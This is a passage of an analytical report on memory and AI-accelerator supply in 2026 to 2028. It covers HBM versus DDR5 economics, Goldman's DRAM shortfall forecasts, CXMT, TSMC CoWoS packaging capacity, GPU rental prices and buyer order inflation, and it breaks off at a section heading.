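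| HBM price per bit, as a multiple of DDR5 | Revenue per HBM wafer, as % of a DDR5 wafer |
|---|---|
| 4.5 | 150 |
| 3 | 100 |
| 2 | 67 |
| 1 | 33 |

HBM3e was at the top of this table in the second quarter of 2025, but the market moved almost to the bottom within about a year. TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025) forecast a multiple of one to two by the end of 2026, but TechInsights found that HBM and conventional DRAM were already close to the same price in the second quarter of 2026.

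Micron's accounts also show the reversal. In the quarter to November 2025, the business unit that sells HBM had a gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) of 66%, compared with 54% for the unit that sells to phone and PC makers. Two quarters later, the margins were 83% and 87%. The comparison is rough because the HBM unit also sells ordinary memory to large cloud companies.

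Makers kept producing HBM partly because they had already sold it. Nvidia opened talks on 2026 supplies in May 2025, when buyers still had more bargaining power, and Micron had settled prices and volumes for all its 2026 HBM by December. TrendForce found that some suppliers did shift capacity towards DDR5 and that the tighter supply of HBM helped them renegotiate the low prices they had agreed. Micron reported in September 2026 that it had sold most of its 2027 HBM at much higher prices, which narrowed the margin gap. TechInsights expects HBM's premium over other DRAM to widen for the rest of the decade.

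Makers could therefore produce more ordinary memory by switching some HBM lines over to it. If HBM's share of wafers fell from 15% to 10%, total bits would rise by 3.7%, which is nearly all of the shortfall Goldman estimates for 2026. But HBM output would fall by a third, and fewer accelerators could ship. AI companies have so far paid enough to prevent this. If they continue to outbid other buyers, forecasters should expect fewer bits from the same fabs.

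### Goldman's balance for 2026 to 2028

Forecasters estimate memory demand by multiplying the number of devices by the memory in each, then adding the results for servers, PCs, phones and other products. Goldman's Giuni Lee and colleagues published their latest count on 23 November 2026, according to 钛媒体's *高盛下调三星电子、SK海力士目标价，维持买入评级*. The figures below come from 陳 (2026), *高盛：記憶體明年最缺 2028恐跌2成*, except for the 2027 supply growth, which follows from the others.

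| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in total DRAM demand | 33% | 24% | 17% |
| The same, in Goldman's earlier forecast | 28% | 20% | 19% |
| Growth in server DRAM demand, without HBM | 63% | 32% | 21% |
| Growth in DRAM supply | – | 22.7% (implied) | 22% |
| Shortfall | 4.1% | 5.1% | 1.2% |
| Growth in CXMT's bits | 48% | 36% | 32% |

Goldman calls 2027 the tightest year in more than 15 years, although the shortfall is only 5.1%. Buyers can't easily replace memory with something else, so even a small shortfall can push prices up a long way before enough of them stop buying.

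Servers account for most of the growth. Micron expects the number of servers shipped to rise by a percentage in the high teens in both 2026 and 2027. If shipments rise 18% each year, Goldman's server figures imply 38% more memory per server in 2026 and 12% more in 2027. Micron also noted that tight supply was making memory per server grow slightly less than it had expected, so the shortage has already reduced the demand that forecasters measure. Goldman likewise cut its forecasts for PCs and phones because expensive memory would reduce both the number sold and the memory in each. It expects PC makers to need 2% fewer bits in 2027 and phone makers 8% more.

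The figures fit together. Set 2027 demand at 100, so that supply is 94.9. In 2028 demand grows to 117, and supply to

94.9 × 1.22 ≈ 115.8

The shortfall is 1.2 units out of 117, or 1.0%. Goldman's 1.2% differs only because its published growth rates are rounded. If the market was in balance in 2025 and demand grew by 33% in 2026, supply at 95.9% of demand would have grown by 27.5%. Micron's supply growth figure, in the mid-twenties percent, fits if 2025 had a surplus of a percent or two, which is plausible because prices were low early that year.

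Goldman had earlier forecast a 3.9% shortfall for 2028. 김 (2026), in *반도체 호시절도 내년까지"…삼전닉스 목표가 잇따라 낮춘 IB들*, attributes the improvement to CXMT's expansion and weak demand from PC and phone makers, but these can't fully explain it. Compounded from the same 2025 base, the new growth rates put total demand in 2028 about 6% above the earlier forecast, because higher server demand outweighs the cuts elsewhere. For the shortfall to narrow anyway, Goldman must have raised its 2028 supply forecast by 8 or 9%. CXMT is far too small to provide all of that, so Goldman must also expect considerably more from the other makers.

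### How far the date moves

The 2028 result depends on the difference between supply growth and demand growth, both of which are large. If demand grows by 12% instead of 17%, it reaches 112 and the market has a surplus of 3.4%. If demand grows by 22%, it reaches 122 and the shortfall stays at 5.1%. Each additional percentage point of demand growth lowers the balance by about 0.85 percentage points.

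The table below converts these into dates by taking each annual figure as the mid-year value and assuming that the gap keeps closing at a steady pace. All rows use Goldman's 2027 shortfall and its 22% supply growth.

| Demand growth in 2028 | Balance in 2028 | When the shortfall reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | Surplus of 3.4% | 1Q 2028 |
| 15% | Surplus of 0.7% | 2Q 2028 |
| 17% (Goldman) | Shortfall of 1.0% | 4Q 2028 |
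| 19% | Shortfall of 2.7% | 3Q 2029 |
| 20% | Shortfall of 3.5% | 3Q 2030 |
| 22% | Shortfall of 5.1% | Never at these rates |

If demand grows eight percentage points faster, relief moves from early 2028 to late 2030. The later dates are less reliable because they assume that the 2028 growth rates continue for years. A demand forecast could easily be off by eight points. Goldman raised its forecast of 2026 demand growth by five points in one revision, when much of the year had already passed. If servers take about half of all DRAM bits by 2028, the 12% case requires server demand to grow by about 11% instead of the 21% Goldman expects. That could happen if the large cloud companies were cautious for a single year.

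Micron and Goldman disagree about 2028 by a similar amount. Micron expects 2028 to be tighter than 2026, which by Goldman's measure means a shortfall above 4.1%. Under Goldman's supply forecast, demand would have to grow nearly 21% to produce that shortfall, four percentage points more than Goldman assumes.

Supply can change the recovery date just as much. If supply grows by 19% in 2028 instead of 22%, the shortfall is 3.5%. Memory makers partly control supply growth, and if they leave cleanrooms partly empty when prices weaken, the surplus in the upper rows of the table will be smaller or come later.

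### CXMT

Goldman assumes that CXMT will increase its bit output by 48% in 2026, 36% in 2027 and 32% in 2028, which would bring it to about 2.7 times its 2025 level. If CXMT's 9% share of revenue in late 2026 is also roughly its share of bits, it would still make only about 10% of the world's bits in 2027 and 11% in 2028.

On those shares, CXMT accounts for about three of the 22 percentage points of supply growth in 2028, which matters because supply and demand are so close. The table shows how different growth rates at CXMT would affect Goldman's 2028 balance if nothing else changed.

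| Growth in CXMT's bits in 2028 | Balance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 0% | Shortfall of 3.6% |
| 20% | Shortfall of 2.0% |
| 32% (Goldman) | Shortfall of 1.0% |
| 45% | Balanced |

Export controls affect every term of CXMT's supply identity. The company can't buy ASML's EUV scanners, which makes it harder to fit more bits on each wafer. Restrictions on other critical equipment, described in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026), can slow its expansion of wafer capacity. US sanctions also block it from getting tools for making HBM. *China's CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions* (Sohail, 2026) reported in July that CXMT was turning to custom 3D DRAM to get around the sanctions.

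By October, CXMT was planning to start HBM3E production within two months. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites a Reuters report that only 20 to 30% of CXMT's chips worked, compared with around 70% at SK hynix. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that CXMT has begun making HBM3E in small quantities. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume as of 25 November. Goldman expects CXMT to enter the HBM market in 2027 with the older HBM2E and HBM3 generations, and to hold 6% of the market in 2028.

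If the usual 3-to-1 ratio reflects yields like SK hynix's, CXMT's low yield means it gives up seven to ten bits of ordinary DRAM for each bit of HBM it makes. Moving 5% of its wafers to HBM would then cut its total output by more than 4%, or nearly half a percent of world supply in 2028. That is a noticeable loss next to a shortfall of 1.2%. China may still accept it because Chinese companies need HBM for their own accelerators.

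Adding CXMT's bits to the world total also assumes that buyers treat them as interchangeable with other makers' bits. This is partly true, since a Chinese phone maker that buys from CXMT leaves more Samsung memory for others. But American cloud companies may be unable or unwilling to use Chinese memory in their servers, so they could still face a shortage after total world supply has caught up with demand.

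### The claim that makers will meet only 60% of demand

In April 2026, Nikkei Asia reported that the big American and South Korean suppliers were raising DRAM production "at a pace that will meet only about 60% of demand". Mujtaba's *Memory Makers Will Only Meet 60% of DRAM Demand Through 2027* quotes the sentence and credits The Verge for the story. Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* limits the claim to memory for AI, while the investment platform Longport extends it to global DRAM supply. A 40% gap seems impossible to reconcile with Goldman's 5%.

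The original story also gave two growth rates from Counterpoint. Production would have to grow by 12% a year in 2026 and 2027 to relieve the shortage, but the makers' plans came to only 7.5%. Starting from balance, this would leave supply 4% short after one year and 8% short after two:

(1.075 ÷ 1.12)² ≈ 0.92

Demand would have to grow by about 39% a year for makers increasing production by 7.5% a year to meet only 60% of it after two years. Production growth of 12% would then fall far short of relieving the shortage. The story's numbers therefore contradict the headline, unless the 60% measures something else. It may be the share of the necessary growth that the makers planned, since 7.5 ÷ 12 is 62.5%. Nobody involved has confirmed this, but it fits the phrase "at a pace".

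The 7.5% is also probably growth in wafers, because Longport describes it as capacity and bit growth that low would be far below the mid-twenties percent that Micron reports. If each wafer also holds about 14% more bits, 7.5% more wafers give 22.5% more bits, almost exactly the supply growth that Goldman's figures imply for 2027. Node migration raises the bits from both planned and necessary wafers, so it doesn't affect the 4% and 8% gaps. Counterpoint and Goldman therefore seem to agree closely about supply, and their estimates of the shortfall are only a few percentage points apart.

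A 60% figure could still be true of what customers ask for. According to *Primary documents*, an anonymous wiki that collects company filings on the memory market, Micron said in December 2025 that it could meet 50 to 66% of demand. 张 reports that customers want more over the next five years than Micron can commit to deliver. But requests can exceed what customers would actually buy, because those who expect to receive only part of an order have reason to ask for more than they need, and some place the same order with several makers.

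The price matters as well. Every figure for demand assumes one, even if nobody states it, because buyers want more memory when it is cheaper. Set purchases at the late-2026 price at 100 and supply at 94.9, which gives Goldman's 2027 shortfall. Suppose that a 1% rise in price reduces the amount buyers want by a third of a percent. At a quarter of the late-2026 price, roughly the level of a year earlier, they would want

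100 × 4^0.33 ≈ 158

and makers could supply 60% of that. The same factories and the same customers thus produce a shortfall of 5% at one price and 40% at the other. The one-third is an assumption chosen to make the two figures meet, but it is a plausible value for a component that buyers find hard to replace.

On the same assumption, a price about 17% higher would eliminate the 5.1% shortfall, because some buyers would drop out. Price ceilings in long-term agreements help prevent such a rise, which is one reason rationing continues. Most of the 40% gap would remain even after rationing ended. If supply exactly met demand at the late-2026 price, makers could still fill only 63% of what buyers would want at the price of a year earlier.

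## How the supply of AI accelerators expands

Cloud companies can't install AI servers faster than suppliers deliver accelerators, so a forecast of memory demand needs an estimate of accelerator output. Accelerators are scarce for a different reason than memory. They go through several production steps, and the step with the least capacity limits total output.

### The chain behind one accelerator

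TSMC prints an accelerator's processor on a wafer using one of its most advanced processes, called 5nm, 3nm and 2nm. A smaller number means a newer and denser process, though the number no longer measures any part of the chip. TSMC then mounts the processor and its HBM side by side on a thin silicon base, a step called CoWoS. Server makers install the finished accelerators in racks with ordinary processors, conventional memory, cooling and network equipment.

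The racks then need a data centre with enough electricity. A 50-megawatt site can run about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 accelerators, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a report by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the GPU rental market. That is about 2.1 kilowatts per accelerator, including everything around the chip, so a million would need 2.1 gigawatts.

Adding capacity at one production step increases accelerator output only until another step becomes the limit. The table shows an invented example, in millions of accelerators a year.

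| Step | Starting capacity | Packaging grows 40% | HBM also grows 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| HBM | 11 | 11 | 13.2 |
| CoWoS packaging | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Server assembly | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Powered data centres | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Accelerators in service | 10 | 11 | 12 |

The 40% increase in packaging raises output by only 10%, because HBM supply then becomes the limit. A forecaster who looks only at packaging would expect 14 million accelerators, overestimating output by more than a quarter.

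The steps also affect each other through prices. According to SemiAnalysis, server makers responded to the jump in memory prices in early 2026 by raising AI server prices by much more than their costs had risen. Some operators then delayed or abandoned their plans. The shortage of ordinary memory therefore reduced the number of accelerators in use, even though accelerators run mainly on HBM.

### The H100 shortage of 2023 and 2024

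Nvidia's H100 became the standard chip for training large language models after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By late 2023 buyers were waiting 8 to 11 months for delivery, according to UBS analysts. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in September 2023 that the shortage was in CoWoS packaging capacity, not chips. TSMC could meet only about 80% of its customers' packaging needs, and Liu expected the problem to ease in about a year and a half.

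TSMC set out to double its CoWoS capacity in 2024 and slightly exceeded that goal. Industry estimates put capacity at around 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 35,000 at the end of 2024. TSMC doesn't publish the figure.

Delivery times fell well before most of that capacity existed. In February 2024 UBS put the wait at three to four months, and in April the head of Dell's Taiwan business put it at 8 to 12 weeks. Part of the improvement came from capacity TSMC had added during 2023. Some probably came from lower demand, because companies that had ordered more H100s than they needed began to offer the surplus to others.

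Rents kept falling for much longer. IntuitionLabs, citing SemiAnalysis, reports that renting an H100 cost $6.62 an hour in late 2023 and $2.83 in February 2026. SemiAnalysis' separate index of one-year contracts reached its low of $1.70 in October 2025. Companies that rent out GPUs, known as neoclouds, had many GPUs by then and cut prices to keep them in use before the next generation arrived.

Packaging remained scarce throughout. In July 2023 TSMC expected the tightness to ease towards the end of 2024, but in October 2025 it was still trying to narrow the gap between supply and demand during 2026, according to a summary in StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. Buyers could get H100s easily by then, but Nvidia had moved on to Blackwell, which needed larger packages, and Blackwell and its competitors used the new capacity. The short H100 waits of 2024 therefore reflected a recovery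 for one product, not for accelerators as a whole.

### Why packaging grows faster than memory

TSMC more than doubled its CoWoS packaging capacity in a year, while a new memory fab takes two to five years to reach volume output. Packaging capacity grows faster mainly because the wiring on a CoWoS base is far wider than the circuits on a modern memory chip. TSMC can therefore make the wiring without EUV scanners, using cheaper tools and a less strict cleanroom.

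Packaging plants can go into existing buildings. In 2024 TSMC bought a display factory in southern Taiwan from the panel maker Innolux to use for packaging. Such a building is hard to turn into a DRAM fab.

Packaging tools take at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). If installation and customer approval take a few more months, a company that already has a building can add packaging capacity in about a year. A memory maker with an empty cleanroom needs 17 to 33 months to add capacity.

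Packaging also costs less. TSMC plans to spend $60–64 billion on capital equipment and buildings in 2026, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Advanced processes will get 70–80% of that ($42–51 billion), while packaging, testing, mask-making and a few other items will share only 10–20% ($6–13 billion).

Larger packages use up part of this growth. Chipmakers measure package size in reticles. One reticle is the largest area that a lithography scanner can print in one exposure, about 858 square millimetres. TSMC already produces five-reticle packages in volume and is developing 9- and 14-reticle versions, according to Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026), which includes a Chinese transcript of the company's October call. Large rectangles fit badly on a round wafer 300 millimetres across. The calculation below assumes square packages.

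| Package size, in reticles | Packages per wafer | Total area used, in reticles |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 60 |
| 9 | 5 | 45 |
| 14 | 3 | 42 |

Enlarging each package from 5 to 9 reticles loses a quarter of the usable area on each wafer, so TSMC would need a third more CoWoS wafers to package the same amount of silicon. This is one reason the company is developing CoPoS, which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel. In July, C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said that the new line needed about another year to mature.

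### Capacity at the end of 2026

TSMC's CoWoS capacity should reach about 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a digest of a report by Taiwan's TechNews. Chen relays market talk of at least 200,000 in 2027. These are supply-chain estimates, but they are consistent with each other and imply that growth is slowing. If capacity reaches 200,000 in 2027, it would rise by 54% that year and 30% in 2028, after more than doubling in 2024.

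The 2027 figure probably describes the end of the year. In July 2026, toolmakers were still waiting for TSMC to divide its orders among them and worried about late deliveries. Tools ordered in August would arrive between March and May 2027 at the earliest and start producing around the middle of the year.

Other companies are taking some of TSMC's overflow packaging work. AsiaAI.FYI names the American packaging firm Amkor and Taiwan's UMC, and describes Intel's EMIB-T packaging as an alternative for custom chips from customers such as Google and Amazon. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that outside packaging firms are expanding too. Wei welcomed the competition in July. Tight packaging capacity was limiting his customers' growth, and the processors Intel packages still need wafers, which TSMC wants to sell.

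The wafers are scarce as well. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that TSMC's 3nm and 2nm processes and its CoWoS packaging were all in short supply, with Nvidia and Apple taking most of the capacity. Apple uses the advanced processes for phone and computer chips, which compete with accelerators for the same production lines. Amazon had recently obtained more 3nm capacity for its own AI chips.

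TSMC doesn't usually add capacity to a process once it has reached its target, but it is building four new fabs for 3nm.

| New 3nm fab | Start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional fab | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 |

The Arizona date is slightly earlier than planned, but a fab that starts in the third quarter of 2027 will put few accelerators into data centres before 2028, because wafers take months to process and the chips must then be packaged, assembled and installed. Some Arizona wafers may also have to be shipped to Taiwan for packaging.

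Like the memory makers, TSMC has quicker options. It is converting 5nm tools to 3nm, shifting work between processes and getting more wafers out of existing lines. It also expects the yearly capacity of its 2nm processes to more than double in 2027, although phone chips will take a large share.

### How large the gap is

TSMC's customers keep raising their requests, which makes the gap between supply and demand hard to forecast. In January 2026 TSMC's management described its own wafer supply, rather than electricity, as the main bottleneck for AI, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. By July packaging was limiting customers, and testing machines had also become scarce, as had power-management chips, which AI data centres use in large numbers. In October, according to 郑's *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (2026), Wei said that the gap was still large and that he couldn't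 tell whether it would widen or narrow.

The only figure on record for TSMC's shortage came from a Deutsche Bank analyst, who said in a question to Wei in July that investors assumed demand for 3nm and newer processes was 30–50% above what TSMC could supply. Wei called the gap "very big" but gave no figure. Demand 30–50% above supply means a shortfall of 23–33% of demand, compared with the 5% shortfall that Goldman expects for DRAM in 2027.

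Much of this difference comes from pricing. Memory prices rose until many buyers gave up, which reduced the measured shortfall. Wei told analysts that TSMC would not raise its prices four- or fivefold, because its customers couldn't survive it. TSMC therefore rations its capacity, and the customers it can't serve still count toward the shortfall. The two percentages don't show that accelerators are five times as scarce as memory.

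More investment is coming, but mostly too late to increase supply in 2027. Wallstreetcn, citing Bloomberg figures, reports that analysts on average expect TSMC to spend $75 billion in 2027, with Goldman at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion. TSMC has said only that it will spend significantly more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years. In July its finance chief, Wendell Huang, saw no bottleneck in its expansion plans. By October he acknowledged that equipment was in tight supply, but stressed that TSMC had arranged its needs with toolmakers well in advance.

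Electricity and buildings have not yet become the limit, at least for TSMC's largest customers. TSMC sent its own teams to check the progress of American data centres and their power supply, partly to make sure its chips don't end up in storage, and reported favourable findings in October. The company has an interest in reassuring investors, but it also has billions of dollars at stake in getting the answer right.

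### What rental prices show

Rental prices are the best public evidence of how scarce accelerators are, since no quarterly survey tracks their prices. H100 rents rose even though, before late 2025, most people in the industry expected them to keep falling as newer Blackwell chips arrived.

| Measure | Date | Dollars per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | October 2025 | 1.70 |
| H100, one-year contract | March 2026 | 2.35 |
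| H100, neocloud transactions | Mid-October 2026 | 2.74 |
| H100, advertised | 12–18 October 2026 | 3.53 |
| B200, implied rent | 28 November 2026 | 9.52 |
| B300, implied rent | 28 November 2026 | 10.85 |

The first two rows come from SemiAnalysis and the next two from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Rents for the B200 and B300, both Blackwell chips, come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The transaction index differs from SemiAnalysis' index, but the two suggest that H100 rents rose by roughly 60% in a year. Such a rise for a chip two generations old is strong evidence of a shortage. In China, a server system with Nvidia's H200 chips, bought for 2.45 million yuan in February 2025, was worth 3 million yuan after more than a year of use, according to sources relayed by TrendForce.

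Advertised prices are a poor guide to this market. In October they were 29% above the prices that customers actually paid. They can also fail to reflect changes in the market, because a provider usually keeps the price of on-demand machines, which customers rent by the hour, fixed for long periods and changes it sharply only after the machines have been full or idle for a while. Most GPU rental takes place under privately negotiated contracts of six months or more.

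SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 market participants every month and checks their answers against real transactions. Its other index, the source of the $6.62 figure for 2023, combines such surveys with prices from cloud companies and online marketplaces, according to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. This mix of sources is why the index can be well above the one-year contract price on the same date.

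Availability showed the shortage more clearly than price. In the spring of 2026, on-demand machines of every type had sold out, and half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for a small cluster of 64 older GPUs had none left. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. Some tenants were dividing up their clusters and subletting them. Large AI companies renewed their H100 contracts, in some cases until 2028, so those machines did not return to the market.

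The wait for new Blackwell machines was then about three to four months, the same wait that had been seen as a sign of the shortage easing in early 2024. Delivery times can stay short during a severe shortage if suppliers only accept orders they expect to fill, so a forecaster should also check how much future output has already been sold.

If supply starts to catch up, the change should appear first as idle on-demand machines, then in one-year contract rents, and probably last in posted prices. The figures for late November don't yet show this. The B300 rent fell 5.7% in a week, but the B200 rent rose 4.7%, and H100 and H200 rents also rose.

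### Graphics cards for consumers

Gaming graphics cards use neither HBM nor CoWoS, so packaging doesn't limit their supply. They depend on GDDR, a type of conventional DRAM, and on processors that TSMC makes with older advanced processes. Nvidia's current cards use the 5nm family, and TSMC is converting some of its 5nm tools to 3nm.

Memory is the more immediate problem for graphics cards. Suppose the 16 gigabytes on a card cost its maker $60 at the end of 2025. If GDDR followed the fourfold rise in conventional DRAM prices, the same memory would cost $240 a year later. The maker could then raise the card's price by $180 or sell a version with half the memory. It can't make small changes to the amount, because the processor's design fixes how many memory chips the card can hold. The price and supply of graphics cards should therefore recover at about the same time as conventional DRAM, even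 if AI accelerators remain scarce.

### How fast computing capacity can grow in 2027 and 2028

The research institute Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. Packaging capacity is a rough test of whether that pace can continue.

CoWoS capacity was about 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, according to industry estimates. If it reaches 130,000 at the end of 2026, 200,000 at the end of 2027 and 260,000 at the end of 2028, average output would be about 102,500 wafers a month in 2026, 165,000 in 2027 and 230,000 in 2028. Output would grow by 61% in 2027 and 39% in 2028. Computing power would grow faster, because newer chips do more work for the same packaging capacity.

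If the world's total computing capacity grew 3.3-fold in 2026, about 70% of the capacity at the end of that year was new. The table sets that year-end total at 100 and shows how it grows if packaging sets the limit and chips don't wear out.

| Yearly gain in computing power per CoWoS wafer | Growth of the total in 2027 | Growth of the total in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2.4-fold | 2.0-fold |
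| 1.5 times | 2.7-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 1.8 times | 3.0-fold | 2.7-fold |

The 2026 figures imply a gain of about 1.8 per wafer, so the bottom row continues the recent pace of chip improvement. Even in that row, growth slows from 3.3-fold to 2.7-fold by 2028. Larger packages waste more of each wafer, so they would move the result towards the upper rows. Packaging at Amkor, UMC or Intel would raise growth, as would Chinese accelerators, which don't rely on TSMC.

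If each packaged wafer carries as much HBM as before, HBM output must also grow by 61% in 2027. Suppose HBM takes 15% of DRAM wafers in 2026, and new wafers and node migration would raise DRAM output by 22% if the product mix stayed the same. HBM's share of wafers would then have to rise to about 20%, and conventional DRAM output would grow by only 15%.

Faster growth in packaging therefore makes conventional DRAM scarcer. If CoWoS reached 230,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027 instead of 200,000, HBM's share would have to rise to nearly 22%, and conventional DRAM output would grow by 12.5%. That is 2.6 percentage points less than at 200,000, a difference equal to half the DRAM shortfall Goldman forecasts for 2027. The servers that house the extra accelerators would also need a lot of conventional DRAM. A forecaster who raises the estimate of accelerator output without lowering the estimate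 of conventional DRAM supply will expect the memory shortage to end too soon.

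## How buyers, orders and contracts change the demand figures

Outsiders can count fabs, tools and packaging lines, but estimates of demand depend heavily on what buyers tell their suppliers they want. During a shortage, buyers ask for more than they use. High prices reduce what they use, and multi-year contracts commit them to memory they may not need when it arrives. Forecasters who assume buyers will use everything they order will expect the shortage to last too long and underestimate how fast orders will fall.

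### Why orders exceed use

Orders usually vary more than sales to final customers, and the swings grow at each step up the supply chain. Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang gave the standard explanation of this bullwhip effect in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997). They traced it to four habits: companies overreact to changes in their own customers' orders, order in large batches, buy early when they expect prices to rise, and exaggerate their needs when suppliers ration.

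Buyers have a reason to exaggerate their orders because a maker that can't fill every order often ships the same fraction of each. Suppose two buyers need 60 chips each and the maker has 100. If both order 60, each gets 50. If one orders 90, it gets 60 and the other gets 40. The other buyer then has the same reason to order 90, and if it does, each gets 50 again. The maker now has orders for 180 chips and an apparent shortfall of 44%, although the buyers need only 120 and the true shortfall is 17%.

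Buyers can also place the same order with several suppliers. In a companion article, Lee and colleagues described computer makers doing this in the DRAM shortages of the 1980s, buying from whichever supplier delivered first and cancelling the other orders.

Expected price changes also alter the demand figures by shifting when buyers order. At the end of 2025, TrendForce initially forecast that contract prices would rise 55–60% in the next quarter. A buyer who believed this forecast could save more than a third of the cost of that quarter's memory by buying early. Buyers who expect prices to fall can save by waiting.

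These habits can turn a small rise in use into a much larger rise in orders. Suppose a buyer uses 100 chips a month and keeps one month's supply in stock. Its use rises 10% just as chips become scarce.

| What the buyer does | Monthly order |
|---|---|
| Orders what it uses, before the shortage | 100 |
| Covers the 10% rise in use | 110 |
| Also builds its stock from 100 to 220 (two months' use) over six months | 130 |
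| Also allows for makers shipping only 80% of what it orders | 163 |
| Also repeats a fifth of the order with another supplier | 195 |
| When the shortage ends, cancels the extra orders and cuts its stock to one month's use over six months | 92 |
| Returns to ordering what it uses | 110 |

Orders almost double and then fall by more than half, although use never falls. If every buyer does the same and makers can ship 115 chips a month per buyer, makers can fill only 59% of their orders at the peak, even though they already produce more than buyers use. Each buyer's stock grows by only five chips a month, so buyers would need two years to reach their target, and chips would seem scarce throughout. Once buyers start running down their stocks, makers have orders for only 80% of their output.

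Nobody publishes figures for duplicate memory orders, but buyers had reason to place them in 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that in the second quarter, suppliers cut shipments to PC makers even though those companies had lowered their own demand forecasts. PC makers that received only part of their allocation had to buy the rest at higher prices from other suppliers or from module makers. A company short of chips will ask several suppliers for the same ones, so a total of the requests will count those chips more than once.

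### Phones and PCs

High memory prices reduce sales of the devices that use it. IDC expects shipments of phones and PCs each to fall by about 14% in 2026 and to fall again in 2027, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). Cheap phones are affected most, because memory makes up a large part of their cost. IDC expects sales of phones priced under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) also predicts that phone and laptop shipments will fall again, because higher retail prices discourage people from replacing their devices.

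Manufacturers are also putting less memory into each device, which compounds the fall in device sales. If a company sells 14% fewer laptops with 10% less memory in each, it needs 23% fewer bits. Counting only devices would miss more than a third of that drop.

TrendForce estimated in August that HBM and server RDIMMs together would take 51% of DRAM bits in 2026, leaving nearly half for phones, PCs, graphics cards, cars and everything else. If demand for those other uses fell by 10%, total DRAM demand would fall by about 5%, roughly the shortfall that Goldman expects for 2027.

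Goldman expects less weakness, forecasting that phone makers will need 8% more DRAM bits in 2027. This is possible even if shipments fall, because the cheap phones that are disappearing hold less memory than the ones that remain. But if shipments fell 5%, the average phone would need about 14% more DRAM, which seems high for an industry trying to save on memory.

Some of the lost demand will come back, because people who keep an old phone for an extra year still need a new one eventually. Micron expects these postponed purchases to support demand later. Falling prices would bring phone and PC buyers back, which would slow the price decline. A market balanced at late-2026 prices could therefore become short again at lower prices.

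### How long cloud spending can keep growing

Cloud providers have so far kept buying at prices that drove others away. TrendForce estimated that contract prices for server DRAM rose 64% in the second half of 2025 and would rise about 270% in 2026. Together, these increases would make server DRAM about six times as expensive as in mid-2025, while drives for data centres would be about 4.5 times as expensive. This is why TrendForce expects memory's share of the large providers' capital spending to rise from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027.

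The 68% share for memory is hard to reconcile with the expected growth in accelerators. It implies that spending on everything else will fall by about a tenth, yet TSMC's packaging output should grow by around 60% in 2027, and processors, buildings and power won't become that much cheaper in a year. Either memory will take a smaller share or the providers will have to spend more than TrendForce assumed. If memory cost as much as TrendForce expects and spending on everything else grew by 40%, total capital spending would rise 76% in 2027, not 50%.

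Morgan Stanley's estimate leaves more room for spending on things other than memory. In September 2026, the bank expected more than half of $1.2 trillion in global cloud capital spending in 2027 to go to memory, according to a headline in Yicai. If 55% of TrendForce's total went to memory, other spending could grow by 27%.

Either way, higher memory prices can't drive spending growth for much longer. If 2025 capital spending is set at 100, TrendForce's figures imply that providers will spend 202 on memory in 2027 and 95 on everything else. Suppose they buy 22% more bits of memory in 2028, in line with Goldman's supply forecast. The table shows how much total spending would have to grow to keep other spending at 95.

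| Change in memory prices in 2028 | Required growth in capital spending |
|---|---|
| 20% rise | 32% |
| No change | 15% |
| 20% fall | –2% |

If memory prices fall by a fifth, providers can buy more each year without raising their budgets. If prices keep rising, they need very large budget increases just to maintain their purchases of processors and buildings. TrendForce noted in July that some providers already had negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more than their businesses brought in. These providers depend on lenders and investors to keep growing. Since memory makers can't cut output quickly, tighter budgets would probably lower prices before they reduced the number of bits sold.

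Providers can also use less memory. TrendForce suggests that they could fit fewer RDIMMs in each server, put less HBM on future AI chips, or explore chips with an AI model built directly into the circuits. Because memory takes 68% of the budget, using 10% less per system saves almost 7% of the total, which gives engineers a strong incentive to cut it. They can change the RDIMMs in a server quickly, but a change in HBM has to wait for a new chip design, so savings on HBM are unlikely to affect demand much in 2027.

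### What the long-term agreements contain

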